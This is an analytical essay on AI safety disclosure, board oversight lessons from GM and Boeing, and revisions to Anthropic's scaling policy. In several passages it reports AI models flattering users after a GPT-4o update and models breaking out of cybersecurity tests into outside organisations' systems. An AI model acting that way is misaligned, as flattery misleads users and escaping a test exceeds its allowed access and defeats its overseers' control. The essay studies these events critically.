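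OpenAI has answered the allegation, but the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no ruling or penalty appears to have become public since. The dispute again depended on a label the company applied to its own model, this time "long-range autonomy". It also gives companies a reason to be careful about what they publish, because the Midas Project built its case from OpenAI's framework and system card.

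### The companies' reasons for publishing less

The most familiar reason for publishing late or not at all is to protect trade secrets. A detailed report might show competitors how a company trained its model or which weaknesses it is working on, and the Seoul promise made an exception for this. The exception can justify leaving out some details, but it does little to explain a delay, because a detail that is secret on release day usually still needs protecting three weeks later. A company can also publish a report without revealing much, as xAI did with its Grok 4 card, which gave test scores and described the model's training in one general paragraph.

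The danger of misuse is a better argument for withholding details. If a company explains which steps in making a pathogen its model can help with, or which jailbreaks work, it gives instructions to the people it is trying to stop. Some withholding is responsible, and the White House promise allowed for it. Companies can usually publish a score without the test questions, as Google and xAI did. However, a malicious user can still use a score to choose which model to try, so a company might reasonably wait to publish it until it has strengthened its safeguards, though that would be an equally good reason to delay releasing the model.

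Frequent small updates also make full reporting difficult. Google's list includes 16 cards for Gemini models dated between February and early November 2026, roughly one every two weeks. Repeating every test for each of them would take experts away from the models most likely to be dangerous. In May 2025 Google limited this work by repeating only some of the cybersecurity tests on a revised Gemini 2.5 Pro, since the first version had reached an alert threshold only in that field. This seems sensible for minor revisions, but it can miss unexpected changes. Bankston warned that versions of a model trained further for special uses can behave very differently from the original, and a routine update to GPT-4o went wrong by making the model flatter users.

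Companies rarely mention their legal exposure, but after the Raines' use of OpenAI's published scores it probably matters too.

### Compelled speech and California's training-data law

xAI has also argued in court that the government may not force it to publish. On 29 December 2025 it sued to block AB 2013, a California law that makes AI companies publish a general summary of the data they used to train their models. The law does not cover safety tests, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains why the case could affect them.

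xAI makes three arguments. It says the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, and discriminates against its viewpoint. It says that disclosure would destroy the value of its trade secrets, which are its property. And it says the law is too vague for a company to know what to publish. A ruling on either of the last two points could end AB 2013 without much effect on other laws. A broad ruling on free speech could threaten SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois.

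The outcome depends largely on how strictly the judges examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Few laws survive that test. California wants rational basis review, which requires only a reasonable connection between the law and a legitimate aim. The trial court chose intermediate scrutiny, which falls between the two, and refused to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and the appeal was still pending when Transformer wrote about it in 2026.

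The company's best precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a case brought by another of Musk's businesses. The Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation, because this forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. An AI developer could make the same argument against having to judge, in a report, how likely its model is to escape human control. It would have a weaker case against having to publish a test's score or date, which are facts about a product it sells.

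Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group that filed a brief supporting California, expects courts to lean towards the state. But he warns that repeated lawsuits could lead courts to suspend and restore these laws unpredictably, even if the companies eventually lose. Under intermediate scrutiny, companies would still have firmer grounds for such suits than California wants.

### The government's own tests

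In 2026 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal agencies over the Trump administration's framework for testing frontier models before release. TechRadar reported that the group complained that the public knew almost nothing about which companies took part, how the tests worked, or what legal authority the government had. The group was also concerned that officials could use the secret process to influence which models companies released and who had access to them. It asked for the unclassified records by 30 September.

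The White House answered that tests related to national security could contain classified information, and that it had no duty to "broadcast" everything that was unclassified. Some secrecy is reasonable for tests of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, and companies withhold such details for the same reason. But an attacker would learn very little from the names of the participating companies or the terms of their agreements.

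The Seoul promise relied on governments to see what companies kept from the public. If a government also keeps its test results secret, outsiders may learn that officials tested a model, but not whether it passed or whether the developer changed anything as a result.

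## How safety information failed to reach the top at Boeing and General Motors

When a company publishes its safety report late, its own directors may know as little as outsiders do. Engineers at General Motors knew for about a decade that the ignition in some of its cars could switch off while the car was moving. A Boeing test pilot found a dangerous weakness in a new flight-control system years before that system brought down two 737 MAX airliners. Neither warning seems to have reached either company's board. Shareholders later sued the directors of both companies in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. GM's directors won in 2015, largely because nobody had warned them. In 2021 a judge let the case against Boeing's directors go ahead, partly because their records hardly mentioned safety.

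### A fault that GM did not treat as a danger

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other GM cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump in the road could move the key from "run" to "accessory", which shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes. The airbags could also fail to inflate, so a driver could lose control of the car and crash without their protection.

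GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had not recalled the cars until 2014. In *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, Valukas (2014) told senators that a single engineer had approved the switch although it was far below GM's specification. Engineers knew about the stalls from the start of production but did not consider them a safety issue. The engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags would fail when the key slipped.

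GM instead classed the stalls as a matter of "customer convenience", according to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*. The classification mattered because a carmaker that decides a defect affects safety must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, within five working days, and then repair the cars. If the defect is only an inconvenience, the carmaker can weigh the cost of fixing it against the benefit, and GM's committees spent their time debating whether any of the possible repairs was worth the money.

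*Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a notice that GM sent to dealers, but not to customers, in February 2005. GM explained that drivers could turn off the ignition by accident, and asked dealers to suggest that customers take unnecessary items off their key chains. The next month, engineers gave one committee two "best solutions", neither of which improved the switch.

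GM staff called it the "GM nod" when everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan, then left and did nothing. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed at others, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*. Valukas could not establish who, if anyone, had made the decisions about the switch. A committee could delay a repair without rejecting it, by asking for a cheaper fix or waiting for another committee. Agreeing to a plan seems to have been easy, since no member had to carry it out personally.

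It took GM nine more years to connect the switch to the deaths and recall the cars.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer who had approved the switch, approves a stronger one but keeps the old part number |
| 2007 | GM staff begin to notice that airbags are failing in Cobalt crashes, and people outside GM connect the failures to the switch |
| 2009 | GM finds that the airbag failures have to do with the position of the key |
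| 2011 | GM's outside lawyers warn that it could owe punitive damages for waiting so long |
| 2013 | An expert working for a dead driver's family takes two switches apart and discovers the change |
| 2014 | GM starts the recall in February |

GM's investigators could not understand why newer cars had a much better accident record, because the switch's part number had stayed the same. DeGiorgio told them he had not changed the switch and later said he did not remember changing it, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

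In 2011 the lawyers warned GM in plain terms that delay could multiply its damages, and GM still took about three years to act. This counts against the argument that written warnings make companies more careful. Part of the reason for the delay may be that such warnings went to people who could only pay claimants. According to ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, GM's in-house lawyers sat on committees whose main job was to value and settle claims, and they disagreed about whether they were also supposed to look for safety problems.

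ACC Docket also defends the lawyers against Valukas's charge that they missed a trend in the claims. It gives an invented example in which claims about the switch rise from 3 a year to 12, while claims about several other parts also rise. A lawyer looking at those figures would have little reason to single out the switch. This is a fair objection to judging the lawyers with hindsight, but it does not excuse the delay after 2011, when outside lawyers had pointed out the problem to them.

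Other critics thought Valukas was too kind to GM. Insurance Journal's *GM Report Uncovers 11 Years of Mishandling Ignition Switch* (2014) notes that he chaired Jenner & Block, a law firm that already worked for the company. He cleared the top executives and the board of having known about the defect. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas* (2014) accused him of leaving out records showing that senior managers did consider stalling a safety defect. If so, the classification was less innocent than he concluded. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, called his findings "deeply troubling" and stressed that he had found no cover-up, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*. Representative Diana DeGette said at a June 2014 hearing that the executives' ignorance was "nothing to be proud of", according to the House Energy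 and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016).

### Training engineers not to write "safety"

In January 2008 GM held a training session for engineers who worked on car interiors. NHTSA later attached the slides to its *Consent Order* (2014), a settlement with GM over the late recall. One slide listed "judgment words" for engineers to avoid. The list included lurid terms such as "deathtrap", "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus", but also "dangerous", "defect", "problem" and "safety". Engineers were to write "issue", "condition" or "matter" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

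Part of this was good advice. The trainers contrasted unhelpful comments, such as "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen", with a report that the windscreen wipers ran for three or four seconds and then stopped for seven or eight minutes, which is much more useful to an engineer. They also told staff to make sure that someone dealt with any risk they identified. But they were clearly thinking about lawsuits too, since their examples of bad writing included a DaimlerChrysler manager's memo that lawyers had used against that company at trial.

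The ban on the word "safety" did the most harm, because GM's duty to recall a car depended on whether a defect affected safety, and engineers who avoided the word avoided the one description that obliged the company to act. The session took place three years after engineers had misjudged the stalls, so it could not have caused that mistake, but it may have made it harder to correct. Some employees also took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. Meta's researchers later received similar advice about wording.

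In the consent order, GM admitted that it had notified the regulator too late. It agreed to disavow this kind of training and to stop postponing recall meetings while it looked for the exact cause of a defect or a way to fix it. Most of the order lasted three years, but these two promises have no end date.

### The price of waiting

The recall covered 2,190,934 cars in the United States. The law allowed a penalty of $7,000 per car, which would have exceeded $15 billion, but capped the total at $35 million. GM paid the maximum, or about $16 a car. The regulator's penalty alone would have given a company very little reason to hurry.

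The other costs were much larger. GM recalled about 13 million vehicles in 2014 over faulty ignition switches and took a $1.5 billion charge against its earnings in the first half of the year, according to Potter Anderson's *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litig*. In September 2015 it agreed to pay $900 million to end a federal criminal investigation.

GM at first acknowledged at least 12 deaths. Its compensation fund, which used a more generous test, eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries and paid about $595 million. No one knows exactly how many of these people an earlier recall would have saved, but the Cobalt had been on sale for only a few months when the committees discussed the switch in early 2005, so a recall then would probably have prevented most of the deaths in that model.

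### What directors owe the company

People injured by a product usually sue the company that made it. Shareholders can also sue the directors for the damage that poor oversight did to the company. In this kind of case, called a derivative suit, the shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any money they win goes to the company, not the victims.

The duty behind these suits comes from *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million over claims that it rewarded doctors for sending it patients. William Allen, who headed the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's main court for corporate disputes, wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to have information about such risks reported to them. Delaware's courts now hold that directors break this duty if they make no real effort to set up a reporting system for the company's central risks, or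 if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings.

In both cases the shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough, and Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for it. Judges have called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory" on which to win a corporate case (Mondaq, 2021).

Shareholders also normally have to ask the board to bring the suit, and few boards would agree to sue their own members. To skip this step, shareholders need specific facts showing that at least half the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability, and they must find those facts before discovery begins. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets them inspect company records if they have a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing. In 2025 the state limited these inspections mainly to formal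 records, such as board minutes and the papers directors received for meetings. Directors' emails are now harder to obtain, which makes the minutes more important.

Pension funds that owned GM shares had their lawsuit dismissed at this early stage. Judge Sam Glasscock held in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation* (2015) that the board had adequate systems for assessing risk. The funds could not show any "red flags that the board consciously ignored", according to Insurance Journal's *GM Directors Off the Hook; Court Nixes Investors' Lawsuit Over Ignition Switch* (2015). The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in *In Re General Motors Company* (2016), one day after hearing argument.

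GM's board had rarely discussed vehicle safety beyond periodic reviews of product quality, according to a New York Times report summarised in the American Bankruptcy Institute's *GMs Board Is Seen as Slow in Reacting to Safety Crisis*. *The Management Friendly Nature of Delaware Courts*, a post on the law blog The Race to the Bottom, criticises the ruling for not requiring directors to build a better reporting system. As long as the board had some reporting system, the directors' best defence was that bad news had not reached them through it.

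The Delaware Supreme Court made that defence harder to use in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries after three people died in a listeria outbreak linked to its ice cream. The lower court had dismissed the suit because the company had safety manuals for its staff and government inspectors visited its factories. The Supreme Court revived it because none of this showed that the board itself had tried to oversee food safety. The board had no committee for the subject and did not discuss it regularly, and its minutes did not show that managers had told directors about positive tests for listeria.

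*Marchand* did not overrule the GM decision, but it required more of directors when a risk is "mission critical", as food safety is for a company that makes only food. Courts have since applied this stricter standard to a drug developer's compliance with federal rules, according to Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*. Boeing's shareholders then applied it to aircraft.

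### Boeing's hurry

Boeing developed the 737 MAX because its main competitor, Airbus, had announced a more efficient version of the A320. Modifying the old 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and would spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators, according to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down in rare situations. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more power over the plane and let it rely on a single sensor. When that sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March, the pilots could not stop MCAS from forcing the nose down. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

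The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the MAX described the commercial pressure on Boeing, which had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million on each plane if pilots needed simulator training. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to keep regulators from thinking MCAS was a significant change.

The committee also found that Boeing had not shared the result of a 2012 simulator test with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the outcome as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, so the regulator depended on the company to report such results.

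In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, warned the head of the programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes, and urged him to halt production. Boeing kept the line running, and Pierson's warning also went no further than management. Investigators traced the two 737 MAX crashes mainly to MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, rather than to factory errors.

### Why the judge let the case proceed

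In 2021, Judge Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the main claims against Boeing's directors in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and safety was not a regular item on its agenda. The audit committee, which handled risk, focused on financial risk. Managers decided when to tell the board about safety, and they mostly reported on production and business matters. Zurn wrote that the board had failed to make "any good faith effort to implement and oversee a board-level system" for safety (quoted in Fortune, 2021).

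She also let the shareholders argue that the directors had ignored a red flag, the Lion Air crash, which came less than five months before the second crash. The shareholders alleged that the board had treated the Lion Air crash as a public relations problem and accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe.

Zurn did not decide whether the directors had broken their duty. At this stage a judge takes the shareholders' factual claims as true and asks whether they would be enough to win, and the parties settled before any trial. Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* reports that she dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers. In 2023 another judge of the same court held in a case about McDonald's that officers also have an oversight duty within their own areas. That duty could matter a good deal, because at both GM and Boeing the information stopped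 well below the board.

### Minutes that never mention safety

The shareholders had used Section 220 to obtain more than 600,000 pages from Boeing before they filed their main complaint. They found very little evidence that the board had discussed safety, and Zurn let them use that lack of evidence against the directors. She reasoned that "exculpatory information not reflected in the document production does not exist", as quoted by the law firm Weil (2021).

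This partly reverses the incentive to keep few records, because directors in an oversight case need documents to show that they asked about the danger. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advises boards to monitor such risks and to record their work in a form they can give to shareholders.

The reversal is only partial. Directors need proof that they received and discussed regular reports, but they do not need the reports to be frank. A bad test result in the board papers can hurt them if they fail to act on it, because it then counts as a red flag. A cautious director might therefore prefer a quarterly report that looks thorough and contains nothing alarming. Managers and lawyers who want to protect the board have a reason to supply one, much as Meta's lawyers softened the slides for the head of Instagram.

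Still, a regular report is better than none, because someone has to collect the figures, and a director who sees them every quarter may ask why one has changed. If it emerges after a disaster that managers left out a serious result, the directors will also have good reason to blame the managers. An AI company's directors could face similar suits, though it is unclear whether a court would treat tests for dangerous capabilities as mission critical when few laws require them.

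### The settlement and the door plug

Boeing's directors agreed to a $237.5 million settlement in November 2021, according to JD Supra. They admitted no wrongdoing, and their insurers paid. Boeing had estimated in early 2020 that the MAX crisis would cost it more than $18 billion, so the company recovered little more than 1% of its losses. Insurance is a large part of why oversight suits deter directors less than the settlement amounts suggest. The directors still spent two years as defendants, during which the press read their emails.

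Boeing also promised to change how it was run. It would add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and keep the jobs of chair and chief executive separate. It would report publicly on safety every year and appoint an ombudsperson to hear concerns from employees who did certification work for the FAA. The board had already created an Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019, after the second crash.

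On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused door opening, blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 during an Alaska Airlines flight. No one died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to repair rivets and put it back without its four bolts. Boeing's procedures required them to record the removal, but investigators found no record of it. In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its factory workers adequately.

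One accident does not prove that the reforms were useless, since they may have prevented others. But a board committee could not review a record that workers had never made, and the ombudsperson's programme was designed for certification staff, not mechanics. In February 2024, almost five years after the second crash, an expert panel appointed under a 2020 law reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety. It also found that some employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had by then built the board-level structure that Zurn found missing, but warnings from the factory still did not always reach it.

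### Normalization of deviance

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are drifting towards the same kind of failure. They borrow the term "normalization of deviance" from Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, until people who wanted to postpone a launch had to prove it was unsafe. On *Challenger*'s last flight, the seals failed after cold weather stiffened them, and seven astronauts died.

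In Vaughan's account, the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe, and were not weighing costs against damages like the company in the first section's worked example. If she is right, higher damages would do little to correct that belief, and a company would do better to give someone who isn't responsible for the schedule the power to stop a launch. Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI developers do this and require managers to answer safety objections in writing.

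GM only partly fits the theory. Its engineers misjudged the stalls from the start rather than gradually coming to accept them, although each year without a recall probably made the fault seem more ordinary.

Barkett and colleagues name four causes of the drift.

| Cause | What they observe at AI companies | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | Intense competition between companies and between countries | People who urge caution now have to prove their case |
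| False assurance from past success | Developers treat benchmark scores as evidence of safety | Each release without a disaster lowers the standard for the next |
| Information trapped within departments | Safety researchers have resigned and complained in public | Warnings do not reach the people who decide on releases |
| Weak independent oversight | Developers write and enforce their own safety frameworks | Standards can slip even if everyone means well |

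Barkett and colleagues' observations are mostly sound, but their inferences have much less support. They cite four works for the claim that the burden of proof has shifted. Three of these date from 2014 to 2018, before ChatGPT, so they cannot show how companies now decide on releases. Barkett and colleagues did not interview anyone at an AI company or examine internal records. Their strongest recent example is OpenAI's report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. That report shows that a test went badly wrong, but not that staff had gradually learned to accept the risk.

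A better example might be OpenAI's release of the GPT-4o update that flattered users, when the company gave good scores more weight than testers' doubts. But even that was a single decision, which OpenAI reversed within days, and normalization would require a series of such decisions, each easier than the last.

The choice of cases also limits the argument. Barkett and colleagues chose *Challenger*, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them so well, but all three were disasters. Many organisations that never had a disaster must also have faced tight schedules and relied on past success. Without studying some of those, it is hard to tell whether the four causes predict failure or are common in any large organisation. Barkett and colleagues admit that "consistency is not proof", and that resignations and revised safety policies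 could equally come from companies that are learning.

They suggest that researchers could tell the two apart by checking what came before every revision of the companies' safety frameworks. The changes should follow new evidence about safety if companies are learning, and competitors' releases if standards are slipping. The idea is sensible but difficult to carry out, because developers release new models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a competitor's release. Researchers would also need to look at whether the new rules are looser and what reasons the company gave for them.

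## Anthropic's promise to pause, its removal and who controls the company

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a good place to start the study of revisions that Barkett and colleagues proposed, because it publishes every version of its safety framework with a list of changes. In September 2023 it promised to stop training new models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and sold shares to the public almost nine months later.

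### How the 2023 promise worked

Anthropic (2023) modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories follow for handling dangerous germs. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at level 2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to be of much use to an attacker. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

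Anthropic had to have one set of safeguards ready before it trained a level 3 model and another before it released one. The first set was mostly security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The second included dozens of hours of red-teaming on each dangerous subject, in which experts would try to get seriously harmful help from the model. Anthropic could release the model only if the experts failed.

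The company also had to test models during training, at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for improvements in training methods). It aimed to set its warning tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If danger began at 600 units, for example, the tests would trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger them, but it would be tested again by 396 units, well before 600.

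If a model triggered a warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to stop training and investigate. If the warning turned out to be false, it could resume after writing better tests and amending the policy. Otherwise, training had to wait until the safeguards were ready. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the model's weights and consider deleting them.

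Anthropic summarised all this as a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its progress outpaced its safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called this perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Such a promise helps because the company decides how it will respond to a bad result before it knows which product the response would delay. The product team then can't argue that this particular launch is too important to postpone. But the board could change the policy containing the promise after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body described below. Anthropic also said it might loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was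 imminent. In a footnote, it rejected the more common excuse that other companies' models are dangerous too.

### Anthropic's list of its own lapses

After a year, Anthropic checked whether it had followed the policy and published four shortcomings, which its page about the framework still lists (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest round of tests three days late. It had replaced some autonomy tests without amending the policy, although an ambiguous passage arguably required an amendment. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. In one field, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin.

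Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk. The delays in testing do seem trivial, and the company said its staff had used the extra days to improve the tests. The omission of some techniques matters more, because it could have made a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic thought this unlikely, but outsiders had to rely on the company's own assessment.

In three of the four cases, the company responded partly by changing the policy. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, clarified the rule on autonomy tests, and explained that nobody could yet measure the safety margin with confidence. It had reasons for these changes; testing every three months, for instance, kept staff repeating tests instead of improving them. But a company that can rewrite its rules whenever it breaks them is hard to hold to any rule, even if each change is sensible.

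Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the list. Nobody outside the company could have known that the tests were three days late, and such admissions can end up in a complaint, as OpenAI's did.

### How the exception for competitors grew

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced several specific rules with more general ones but kept the central promise, a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

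In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic set out what it would do if a model needed level 3 safeguards that were not ready. It could use temporary measures that gave the same protection. If that was not possible, it would withdraw the model or, if the missing safeguards were those against theft, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

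But by 2025 Anthropic had added, in another footnote, that it "might decide to lower" its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that it would then be adding little to the total risk. It would have to admit how high that total was and press the US government to regulate. In 2023 Anthropic had contemplated loosening its rules only in response to something like a rogue state, and only after consulting governments.

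The same version narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with access to the weights. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at level 3 came from large numbers of ordinary users. That may be right, but Anthropic reduced the requirement eight days before it had to meet it for the release of Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 safeguards.

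| Version | What Anthropic would do without adequate safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Not train or release models capable of catastrophic harm |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Use equivalent temporary measures, or else withdraw the model or pause training, with a possible exception if a competitor went ahead |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay highly capable models only if it had a clear lead, or if competitors had strong safeguards that it did not match |
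| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | The same, with a statement that it may also pause in other cases |

### What Anthropic promises now

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter safeguards are in the second list, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

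Anthropic still commits to delays in two situations, both involving models able to double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". In the second, all its competitors at that level can show strong safeguards, and Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

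The first situation may rarely arise. A model typically leads Epoch AI's index of capabilities for only about seven weeks, so a company would seldom have clear evidence that nobody was close behind. Both commitments also apply only when a delay would set Anthropic back relatively little, because it would either be well ahead or be catching up with competitors that already had safeguards in place. They do not cover a close race against careless competitors, the case that worried people most in 2023.

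In exchange, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its models' dangers and explains whether the benefits justify them. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades itself on them. If it justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks that competitors already pose, both the board and the trust must approve the report. This is stricter than before, when the trust only had a right to be consulted about lowering the safeguards.

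### What one company achieves by pausing alone

Anthropic's main argument is that the public cares about the total risk from all AI developers, not the risk from any one of them. It says that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

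The strength of this argument depends on the kind of risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that two developers each have a model with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the two risks are independent, as when each model might escape its own developer's control, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. One developer can nearly halve this, to 5%, by pausing alone. If the danger is that a terrorist will get help from whichever model is available, the two risks overlap almost completely. A pause by one developer then achieves very little, because the terrorist can use the other model.

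Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger for the risk of misuse than for the risk of accidents inside its own company. Anthropic could reply that its pause would also make the remaining developer more careless. In the example with separate dangers, the other developer's risk would have to rise from 5% to 9.75% to cancel the benefit of the pause. That might happen, but Anthropic does not estimate the effect in its policy.

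Every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It would like third parties, ideally under national regulation, to decide whether each developer's safety case is good enough.

### Did the promise go when it began to cost something?

An executive told TIME that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Critics answered that competitors were the reason for making a commitment in the first place. Without pressure from them, a company would have less need to bind itself.

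Semafor also quotes a board member who wrote that the company had moved away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in this way. He said they contrasted it with vaguer statements about not advancing AI capabilities and invited him to hold the company to it. Nobody else can check those conversations, but his account fits how Anthropic described the commitment to the British government.

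Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Anthropic's best defence is that it had always reserved the right to amend the policy. But many people seem to have relied on the promise without realising how easily the company could withdraw it.

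The timing gives the critics some support. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic said it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached the next threshold for automating AI research, so the old policy might soon have imposed new requirements. However, the immediate requirement at that threshold was a written case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risk that its models might pursue goals of their own. Anthropic published such a report for Claude Opus 4.6, also on 10 February. The public record doesn't show that the company would soon have had to pause.

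A pause would certainly have put far more money at risk in 2026 than in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise as a small company. It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, against $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). That growth is consistent with the critics' explanation, but also with Anthropic's, because its competitors had grown too.

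### What Anthropic did stop in 2026

The company nevertheless stopped some of its work that summer. It halted its external cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, after finding that models had broken out of tests and into the systems of outside organisations. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Training environments are simulated tasks in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. Anthropic described these measures in a 31 August post titled *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

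The new policy does not seem to have required either step. After readers questioned version 3.0, Anthropic had added that it was free to pause whenever it chose. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even outside the two situations in which it commits to delay. The summer's events are evidence that Anthropic meant this.

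These pauses are weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would hold back a valuable product. Anthropic stopped some tests and part of its training, but customers kept using its existing models. Its revenue rose 47% that quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company also acted after its models had reached other people's systems, whereas the 2023 policy was supposed to stop training at a warning sign, before anything had gone wrong. Halting the evaluations also had a drawback for safety, because Anthropic would learn less about its models' hacking abilities until it could resume them safely.

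### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's leaders made these decisions while the company was still private. On 26 October 2026, the company applied to list its shares. It filed an amended prospectus on 2 November and began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at around $2 trillion.

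Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement that US companies file before selling shares to the public, describes a "novel" structure that separates voting power from financial ownership.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others, including the founders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
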